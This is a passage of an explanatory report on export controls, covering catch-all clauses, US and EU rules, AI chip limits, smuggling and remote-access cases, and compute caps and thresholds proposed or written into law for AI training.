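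The initiative also made up for shorter lists. As the Cold War ended, the United States removed many goods from control, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. In 2000, more than 95% of its exports were subject to its export regulations but not on the control list. Licensing them all would have been impractical, so the catch-all clause required licences only for sales with a suspect end use or end user. As with the chemical weapons treaty's general purpose criterion, whether an item is controlled can depend on who is buying it.

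An American exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to believe, that its goods will support a weapons programme. To help exporters judge this, the government publishes "red flags", signs that a buyer may not be genuine. Nilsson gives the example of a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. Exporters complained that they still could not tell which buyers worried the government, so it began to inform them by letter or by publishing buyers' names. Once it has done so, it treats exporters as having been told.

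The initiative also bars Americans from knowingly supporting such a weapons programme, even if the goods come from another country. Otherwise, an American broker could have arranged the sale of foreign parts without any American goods crossing a border.

### Article 4 of the EU regulation

The EU's catch-all clause is now in Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). It covers unlisted dual-use goods that are or may be intended, "in their entirety or in part", for any of three end uses:

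- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, which includes building the goods into military equipment and using them to produce it;
- parts for military goods that someone earlier exported from the EU without permission.

Two of these end uses refer directly to parts. An ordinary bearing meant for a tractor is not controlled, but the same bearing is controlled if its maker learns that an embargoed army's supplier will put it in a tank.

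An exporter's duties depend on what it knows, and the EU divides this more finely than the United States.

| What the exporter has | EU | United States, for a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the government | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Actual knowledge of the end use | Must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence | Needs a licence |
| Warning signs, but no certainty | Needs a licence only if national law says so | Needs a licence if the signs give reason to believe |
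| No notice and no warning signs | No licence | No licence |

Suppose a company receives an order for unlisted vacuum pumps from a trading firm that has no factory, offers cash and refuses to say who will use them. In the United States, the company cannot protect itself by asking no questions. It must resolve these red flags before shipping, or apply for a licence. In the EU, if the buyer admits that the pumps are for a missile plant, the company has to stop, tell the authority and wait for its decision. Asking for permission is a fairly small burden for an honest exporter, because a harmless sale should be approved.

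The embargo condition leaves a large gap. Stewart points out in *EU trade in dual-use items with conflict-affected regions*, a study for the European Parliament, that many countries in conflict are not under a UN or EU arms embargo. For those countries, EU governments cannot use the military end-use rule to stop unlisted goods, even when the exporter knows that an army will use them. They can, however, adopt a national list under Article 9 for reasons such as public security or the prevention of terrorism. Under Article 10, another member state can then rely on that list to inform an exporter that it needs a licence, as SIPRI describes.

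### Foreign products with American parts

American law has incorporation rules, which extend export controls to some foreign products that contain American parts. Without these rules, a company could easily evade controls at the border by buying parts in the United States, assembling a machine elsewhere and selling it to anyone.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product sent to most destinations comes under American control if its controlled American content is worth more than 25% of the product's price. The limit is 10% for a few countries, such as Iran. Content is controlled if it would need a licence when sent to the same destination by itself.

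For example, a Malaysian factory sells a measuring machine for $100,000, including $18,000 of controlled American sensors. That 18% share is below the usual limit but above the limit for Iran, so the factory needs an American licence to sell the machine to Iran but not to most other countries. If the factory adds a $9,000 controlled American component without changing the price, the share rises to 27%, above both limits. Raising the price to $110,000 would lower the share to about 24.5%, back under the usual limit, which is why the rule uses the fair market price rather than the invoice price.

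Unlike the limit on each engine, this rule adds up the value of the parts. But a part's value is a poor measure of what it contributes. A $200 chip may guide a $100,000 drone while making up only 0.2% of its price. The United States therefore sets the limit at zero for some sensitive content, including many military parts going to embargoed countries.

The *foreign direct product rule* can apply to a product with no American parts. It covers certain goods that a foreign factory makes directly from American technology or software, or with equipment derived from such technology. A chip made in Taiwan may need an American licence because of the machines that made it. Whether the rule applies usually also depends on the destination or the buyer. The American government widened the rule in 2020 for the Chinese company Huawei, in 2022 for Russia, and later that year for advanced chips.

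This approach works only because foreign factories depend on American tools and software that they cannot easily replace. It is closer to controlling a key part than to banning a purpose, except that the tools and software stay in the factory instead of going into the product. It also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to develop tools without American technology, which could weaken the control over time.

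### Special parts and ordinary bolts

Export control lists often cover an item together with parts *specially designed* for it. A broad reading of that phrase would cover every screw in a military helicopter, while a narrow one would let a supplier sell the whole helicopter in pieces. The United States adopted a detailed two-step definition in 2013.

The first step is broad. It covers any product whose development gave it the properties needed for the performance described in the list, and any part for use in or with a listed item. The second step exempts parts that meet any one of several conditions. Fasteners such as bolts, washers and rivets are exempt whatever their shape, and so are springs and wire. A part is also exempt if it is equivalent to one used in an unlisted product already in production, or if its maker developed it for both listed and unlisted products.

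A bracket made only for a military helicopter is therefore controlled, but the bolts that hold it are not, even if they are an unusual size. A pump that also fits a civil helicopter in production is exempt too. This exemption resembles Justice Souter's test in *Thompson/Center*, under which a lawful second use could take gun parts outside the Act. But an invented second use is less likely to satisfy the export rule, because a company that says it developed a part for both markets needs documents from the time of development, and one that relies on an existing civil product has to identify one that is in production.

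The definition lets exporters predict fairly well whether the list covers a part, but it leaves out some parts that matter. If a weapon depends on a part that its maker took from a civil aircraft, the part is probably exempt from the list, and only a catch-all clause or a rule about the buyer can cover it.

### Licences, refusals and differences within the EU

The EU's published totals do not separately count refusals made under catch-all clauses, so it is hard to tell how often governments use them. In 2024, EU governments refused 487 dual-use transactions, worth €0.2 billion, and granted 18,549 individual licences, or about 38 for each refusal. The Commission's category "other/non-listed items" made up €3.2 billion, or 9%, of the value of individual authorisations. This category is wider than the catch-all clause, but it suggests that governments do control unlisted goods in practice and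 often approve the trade.

A low refusal rate is weak evidence of whether the clause works, because companies that expect a refusal may never apply, and dishonest exporters will not apply either.

EU enforcement of export controls increased between 2020 and 2024. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2022) recorded 78 breaches of export control rules and 15 penalties in 2020. In 2024, there were 270 breaches and 144 penalties or fines. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, since the Commission issued new data collection guidelines in 2024, and some from closer attention to exports after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Refusals fell from 559 to 487 over the same period, so there is no sign that EU authorities were turning down more trade.

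The rules also differ within the EU. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 member states and two regions of Belgium require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. The other 11 member states, including Germany and France, do not. A buyer whose vague answers would stop a sale in Denmark can therefore try a German company, which has no duty to apply for a licence until it knows about the end use or the government informs it.

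The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) counted only seven such states, plus part of Belgium. The real increase is smaller than the difference between these figures, because the earlier list marked Italy "no" although its law had been in force since 2018. The Netherlands changed from "yes" to "no", but it has a stricter rule for Iraq. Anyone in the Netherlands who arranges the sale of any of 37 chemicals to Iraq needs a licence, whoever the buyer is. No one has to prove suspicion under that rule, but it also burdens Iraqi companies with ordinary needs.

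### Proving what an exporter knew

A catch-all clause makes knowledge part of the offence, which prosecutors often find hard to prove. Officials can also ruin a later prosecution by saying nothing about a sale they have reason to doubt, as happened in the Matrix Churchill case. Written notice to the exporter avoids this problem because it records the government's concern.

In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a man who had tried to send riflescopes to Indonesia without a licence. He had tried to conceal the shipment, but the judges found no adequate proof that he knew this model needed a licence. The State Department had decided that the model was a military item but had not published the decision. The government maintained that the riflescopes were on a control list, but for unlisted goods, prosecutors usually also have to prove that the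 defendant knew about the customer's plans.

Heavy penalties do not solve this. An American exporter who commits a criminal violation can face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the government can also impose civil penalties, often without proving a guilty state of mind. But under a catch-all clause, exporters do not break the law by shipping without a licence if they neither knew nor had reason to believe that the goods were for a restricted use or user, and the government had not notified them.

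### Western components in Russian weapons

Russia's war against Ukraine has tested these rules on a large scale. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems. It found at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. At least 80 were subject to American export controls. The study did not identify the other 370 or so, about 82%, as being on a control list.

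The listed components show that Russia could get around licensing, and the unlisted ones show how much of a modern weapon can be made of electronics that no list covers. The EU has had an arms embargo on Russia since 2014, so its catch-all clause already applied to unlisted goods that an exporter knew were for the Russian military. But a chip maker sells millions of parts through distributors and rarely knows who the final buyer is.

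These findings do not measure how well the 2022 controls worked, because manufacturers may have built the weapons from parts bought years earlier. Trade data are better evidence. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics, working with an international group on sanctions, estimated that Russia's imports of important battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% lower than before the sanctions. Many of these goods came through third countries. The controls probably made the goods more expensive and harder to find, but did not cut off the supply.

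Governments responded by relying less on what exporters know. In 2024 the EU restricted exports of more "advanced technology items" to Russia, based on information from the battlefield, and targeted companies in other countries that supported Russia's arms industry. A coalition of 39 members has adopted substantially similar controls. Banning whole categories of goods for one destination makes their end use irrelevant, but sellers can still declare a false destination.

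### Companies owned by listed companies

Governments can also avoid arguments about what an exporter knew by naming the buyer. The US *Entity List* names foreign companies and other bodies that can receive American goods only under licence, often including goods that appear on no control list. It began in 1997 with buyers linked to nuclear proliferation. A committee drawn from several government departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

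Buyers can get around a list of restricted companies by setting up a new company. Until 2025, restrictions on a listed company applied to its branches in the same country but not to a legally separate subsidiary, unless the government listed that subsidiary too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, published on 30 September 2025, explains that listed companies could use new foreign companies to obtain goods. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had to keep issuing rules to add these companies to the list. Drug authorities faced a similar problem with designer precursors.

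The new *affiliates rule* automatically restricts any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. The listed companies' shares are added together, so a supplier is restricted if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a factory, the factory is restricted, even though the listed company's indirect share is only a quarter.

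A listed company could try to avoid the rule by reducing its stake in an affiliate to 49%, much as gun companies sold frames that were just short of finished. The affiliate would not be restricted automatically, but a significant minority stake is a red flag that calls for further checks. An exporter that cannot determine the ownership percentage must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping.

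This makes compliance harder, because the government's published list no longer names every restricted company. Exporters have to investigate ownership in countries where records may be secret or incomplete, and they can be liable even for an honest mistake. The bureau replied that many already do this work, since the Treasury has long used a 50% test for financial sanctions. That is a fair answer for a large bank or manufacturer, but less so for a small exporter that has never needed to trace its customers' shareholders.

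The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025. The bureau estimated that exporters would submit 245 fewer licence applications during the year. The rule may still have had a large effect, because many exporters would probably have dropped a restricted customer instead of applying.

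The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. In December 2026, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is again exempt from the parent's restrictions unless it is listed itself. A seller who knows that the subsidiary will pass the goods to its parent still needs a licence, but the government would have to prove that knowledge.

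## US export limits on AI chips

A catch-all clause depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. In October 2022 the US government decided this was too weak a basis for controlling advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explained that China joins its civilian and military research so closely that exporters struggle to tell which goods are for a weapons programme. The rule therefore required a licence to send China any chip above set performance limits, whoever the buyer was, and the bureau would refuse applications by default. It expected the new licence requirements to bring 1,600 extra applications a year.

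The permitted part is a chip below the limits, and the concern is a large cluster of chips working together. Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A limit on each chip therefore has the same gap as the limit on each engine. But AI chips are better suited than most goods to control of a key part, because a few factories make virtually all the powerful ones.

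### The two limits of October 2022

A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Processing power was measured by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The limit was 4,800, equivalent to 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit for link speed as 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined.

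The limit on links was relevant to clusters, in which many chips train one model. Each chip does part of the calculation and keeps exchanging results with the others, so slow links leave chips waiting. But the rule applied only to chips with both features, so a designer could avoid it by reducing either one. Nvidia, the American company that designs most leading AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a legal version of its A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It later made the H800, also legal to sell, in the same way from the more powerful H100.

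Slower links between chips slow down training somewhat, but engineers can recover part of the lost speed by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 limits were "nearly comparable" for training AI models.

### Performance density

The 2023 revision took effect on 17 November, about 13 months after the first limits. It dropped the test of link speed and renamed the measure of processing power *total processing performance* (TPP). It also added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced transistors. A chip for data centres now needed a licence if it had either:

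- a TPP of at least 4,800; or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A second tier covered chips just below these limits. It applied to chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter had to notify the government before sending such a chip to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

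The bureau said the density test was meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal the restricted ones. The table applies the 2023 rule to five hypothetical data-centre chips exported to China.

| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Rule | Chips needed to pass 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 800 | 6.25 | Licence | 1 |
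| B | 2,000 | 300 | 6.67 | Licence | 3 |
| C | 2,000 | 500 | 4.00 | Notification | 3 |
| D | 2,000 | 800 | 2.50 | None | 3 |
| E | 1,500 | 200 | 7.50 | None | 4 |

Three B chips have a combined TPP of 6,000. Without the density test, a designer could have split a large chip into smaller ones like B and sold them freely. The test prevents this for chip B but not for chip D, even though three D chips have the same combined TPP. It also doesn't cover chip E, which is very dense but has a TPP below 1,600.

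The test makes evasion more expensive. Three of chip D use 2,400 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 900 for three of chip B, and would probably also use more electricity. But the rule still applies to each chip separately, so buying ten thousand of chip D is as lawful as buying one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise finds that the controls rest on the assumption that buyers can be stopped from "aggregating lower-performance chips" but provide no way to stop them.

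Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, resembled chip D. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 both fell just short of the second tier. Since the rule no longer limited link speed, the H20 could have links of 900 gigabytes per second, faster than those that had put the A100 over the limit in 2022. The revision restricted the A800 but allowed a slower chip that was well suited to linking with others.

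A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is also exempt if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, which exempts ordinary gaming hardware. So two identical products can differ in status because of how their sellers present them, as under ATF's rule on unfinished frames.

Exporters persuaded the bureau to make one part of the rule less open-ended. The 2022 version also covered any other item on the control list that matched the performance limits. Companies complained that they could not work out which items these were, so the bureau named nine categories instead.

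### What American companies may now sell to China

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. These controls again targeted a key part, because a processor that spends most of its time waiting for data is of limited use for AI. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

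In January 2026 the government relaxed the limits for some powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain sales to China. Qualifying chips include Nvidia's H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the main limit. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American customers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users.

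The performance limits still determine which chips need a licence, but Chinese companies may now get permission to buy some chips that exceed them, such as the H200. Some much weaker chips still need a licence.

### Renting chips in other countries

The 2023 revision also required a licence for sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they operated. The retreat from the Diffusion Rule made some exporters doubt that the requirement still applied. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed that it did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips abroad that someone else owned.

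The Singapore-based company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Customers that could not lawfully buy the chips could thus use them over the internet. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

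The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on remote access in October 2023 but did not regulate it until 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits.

The new rule considers the combined performance of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with a total TPP above 12 million. That is the combined TPP of 2,500 chips at the main per-chip limit, or of roughly 760 H200s. The total can come from a single data centre or from several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work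 as one system.

This resembles the rule on coupled engines and has a similar weakness. Suppose four unconnected data centres each rent Chinese companies chips with a total TPP of 10 million. The combined total is 40 million, but no single site exceeds the limit. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers. Separation hinders a customer less in running many small tasks than in training one large model. Training a model across all four sites would require connecting them, and they might then count as linked.

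Other parts of the rule are stricter. The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips, and foreign server makers cannot use the usual exemption for products with little American content. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence for the chips themselves, unless they have an American parent company.

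The new rule seems to have affected business quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. The paper also notes that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule applies to exports and transfers of chips, so it does not readily cover hardware that stays in America.

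### Smuggling cases and the Senate inquiry

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company that was an official Nvidia partner, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. These two cases don't show how common smuggling is.

American officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips reached China, which the company denies. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the government's request and could not find about 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said that "substantially" all of them were accounted for after visits to more warehouses.

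In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

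Both statements can be true, because a manufacturer that sells to a distributor without knowing of a diversion may have broken no rule. Catch-all clauses are hard to enforce for the same reasons. The senators want to establish what Nvidia knew. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said members of both parties were concerned about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, also asked why the government had allowed Nvidia's sales. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

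Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation and name two bills, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) and MATCH. RASA would let the government control remote access directly rather than through chip exports. Bills that the current Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group compares strict enforcement with trading controls away for Chinese concessions, and considers something in between more likely.

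### How much computing power reached China

Nobody has a reliable count of all three routes, and the estimates use different units.

| Route | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sales of H200s since December 2025 | About 40,000 chips | Grunewald |
| Rental and smuggling together | Almost half of China's AI computing power | Grunewald |
| Smuggling through Malaysia, 2024–25 | About $3 billion | Juniewicz |
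| Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Nanos and colleagues |

The figure for permitted sales greatly understates the total because it leaves out the A800s, H20s and other chips that Nvidia sold lawfully in earlier years.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, China may record where a server was made, while the exporting country records where it was sent.

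Nanos and colleagues used similar data to estimate that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China in 2026. The customs category includes ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 suggest that many were AI servers. The researchers' firm sells data on the chip supply chain, and some of its sources are private, so outsiders can check the customs figures more easily than the total of 1.5 gigawatts. Grunewald notes that $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would need over 100 megawatts. At about that ratio, $11 billion of servers would need 440 megawatts, so most of the 1.5 gigawatts would have to come from other years or from shipments missing from the customs figures.

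### Whether the limits slowed Chinese AI

The best evidence that the limits matter is the weakness of China's own supply. Somala and Bye estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (September 2026) that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. Part of the gap comes from separate controls on chip-making equipment, but the gap still means that Chinese developers cannot easily replace the Nvidia chips they are unable to buy. The smuggling cases are further evidence, since few people would risk prison for chips that had good legal substitutes.

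Chinese developers have still stayed fairly close to the leaders. More than four years after the first limits, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts their possible lag at up to nine months. If Grunewald is right, they have also obtained almost half of their computing power through routes the limits were meant to close. The limits may also be helping China's chip industry by steering customers to it. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to dominate the Chinese market, but even a 90% share could amount to little computing power if chips are scarce.

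A large shortage of chips can leave developers only a short way behind, because they keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a developer with 1/25 of a rival's computing power would need about nine months to three years to match what the rival can do today. This is a rough guide, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips and no company devotes all its chips to one model.

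The limits have therefore probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat, though nobody can observe how far it would have progressed without them. The November 2026 rule offers a better test. If rented chips were as important as Grunewald estimates, Chinese developers that relied on them should release new models more slowly in 2027 than those with their own chips. A wider gap between Chinese and American models would be harder to interpret, because American companies are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models.

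## Limits on AI computation and the systems that can be built beneath them

The November 2026 chip rule adds up the computing power that a data centre supplies to Chinese companies. Some proposals for governing AI would similarly add up the computation that AI systems use and set a *compute cap*, a legal limit on the computation anyone may use to train or run them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has published a detailed version that counts every model contributing to an answer. If the counting works, it would deal with the problem of two engines on one shaft, where models that are each under the cap are combined to exceed it.

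### A cap on everything behind an answer

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to stop companies from building AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. His plan has four parts: reports on computation, hard caps, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and licences with conditions that tighten as systems become more capable. The caps would forbid any AI output that took more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce, and any system that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Governments could adjust both figures. When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, no model had used 10^27 FLOP.

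Below the caps, companies could keep building what Aguirre calls tool AI, which stays under human control. He encourages them to combine several models and ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor and understand. No single component would come close to the forbidden kind of AI, and only the combined system would be "both highly general and highly capable".

Aguirre therefore expects people to build strong systems from weaker parts. An *assembled agent*, an autonomous system built from models that each stay under a limit, could contain the same parts as one of these permitted tools. The two differ in how much people control them, which a count of operations cannot measure. He leaves that difference to the liability and licensing rules and treats the caps as a backstop.

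Most counts of training compute cover one model. Aguirre starts from an output, such as an answer or a piece of code, and traces back every digital computation that could have changed it. He calls these computations the *compute causal graph*. They include producing the output, training the model and preparing its training data. If another AI system supplied some of the input, the computation behind that input counts too. The tracing stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence.

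The 10^27 FLOP cap applies to this total, called the *Output Compute*. For a fine-tuned model, which a developer has trained further on selected material, the total includes both the original and the additional training compute. For a *distilled* model, which learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", it also includes the teacher's training compute. If a company distils a small model from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, every answer from the small model breaks the cap, however little compute it takes to run.

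### Four models, or four copies of one

Suppose a company has four different models, each trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. All four work on a problem, and one of them writes the final answer. The answer's Output Compute is at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which exceeds the cap even though each model is well below it.

Now suppose the company uses four copies of one model. The copies share a single training run, which appears only once in the causal graph because the graph is a set of computations. On this reading, the training total is 3 × 10^26 FLOP whether the company uses four copies or a thousand. The company can also turn the copies into specialists while increasing the total only slightly, because only the extra training is added.

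| What feeds the answer | Training behind it (FLOP) | Within the 10^27 cap? |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained with 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^27 | No |
| Four different models, 3 × 10^26 each | 1.2 × 10^27 | No |
| Four copies of one 3 × 10^26 model | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Four fine-tuned versions of that model, with 10^25 extra each | 3.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Four 3 × 10^25 models distilled from one 8 × 10^26 teacher | 9.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

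The limit on speed is therefore the main constraint on teams of copies. By Aguirre's rough ratio, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. The blog post *my picture of the present in ai* lists the same chip at twice as many operations per second because it counts operations on shorter, 8-bit numbers, so by its figure 50,000 chips would reach the limit. The American chip rules adjust for the length of the numbers, and a legal cap on FLOP/s would need a similar convention.

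Either way, the limit would allow a very large team of AI copies. By Pistillo and Villalobos's rule of thumb, a model trained efficiently with 3 × 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 2 × 10^12 FLOP to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A copy writing 100 tokens a second would use about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so some 500,000 copies could work together within the limit. About 5,000 could run on a cluster too slow to trigger Aguirre's strictest hardware checks, which begin at 10^18 FLOP/s and include regular permission from a remote supervisor.

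The 10^27 cap would eventually stop the largest team too, because running the copies adds to Output Compute. The 500,000 copies would start 7 × 10^26 FLOP below the cap and would reach it in about 81 days if each step fed into the next. But the count leaves out computation done before a significant human change. If a manager rewrote the team's plan after two months, much of the earlier work would probably no longer count. The cap's effect would therefore depend as much on the definition of "significant" as on the number in the statute.

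The speed limit is also hard to apply to a business with many customers. As an approximation, Aguirre equates a model's running speed with the speed of the whole cluster that serves it. But a cluster of 200,000 chips might answer a million unrelated questions at once, none of which uses much computation. A law that measured the whole cluster would restrict this ordinary service, much as the rule on easily coupled engines might restrict a farmer with two pumps. If the law measured each answer instead, officials would need to know which tasks belonged together.

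The caps also bind only companies that create or host models, not their users. A user could send one problem to models at four companies and have a small model on her laptop combine the replies. The computation behind the combined answer might exceed 10^27 FLOP, yet each company would have supplied a lawful part, like the three friends who each keep a third of a machine gun. Aguirre's plan would partly remedy this by eventually requiring companies to attach a cryptographically certified computation total to every output. A company could then reject any input that would take its own answer over the cap, but no one would check the answer combined on the laptop.

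### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have so far used training compute to decide which developers must test their models, report on them or publish safety plans, rather than to impose bans.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act counts "cumulative" computation, which includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data before release. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

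California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. It replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Of these texts, SB 1047 came closest to mentioning scaffolding. It would have covered a copy of a regulated model "that has been combined with other software", so a developer could not have avoided the bill's requirements by adding tools and memory to the model. But this clause applied only if the original model was over the threshold. Four models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, joined by the same software, would not have been covered.

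An earlier draft of SB 1047 partly addressed training that needs less computation. It also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature dropped this provision before the final vote. It would have covered a single efficient model, but it did not count the combined performance of several weak ones.

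| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Fine-tuning | Several models in one system | Computation used in running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | 10^27 | Counts | Added up | Counts, with a separate speed limit |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counts | Not added up | Does not count |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts | Not added up | Does not count |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, costing over $100 million | Counts only if the original model is over the threshold | Covered only if one of them is over the threshold | Does not count |
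| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10^26 | Unclear | Not added up | Does not count |

An assembled agent may still come under other rules. The AI Act also regulates AI systems by use, so an agent that screens job applicants is subject to legal requirements however much computation its models took to train. But the thresholds all apply to one model at a time.

### Four ways to need less training

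Developers can also make a single model more capable than its training compute suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that could become loopholes and propose a correction for each.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | An extra 15% of training can add general abilities | Count fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original training |
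| Reusing a model to train another, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times less training | Cover the new model if its teacher was over the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parts | 20% to 76% less training | Lower the threshold to match the saving |
| Using more computation for each request | About 100 times less training, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

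These figures are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most come from experiments designed for other purposes. The tenfold reduction from reuse is an upper estimate. In one set of results they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold reduction.

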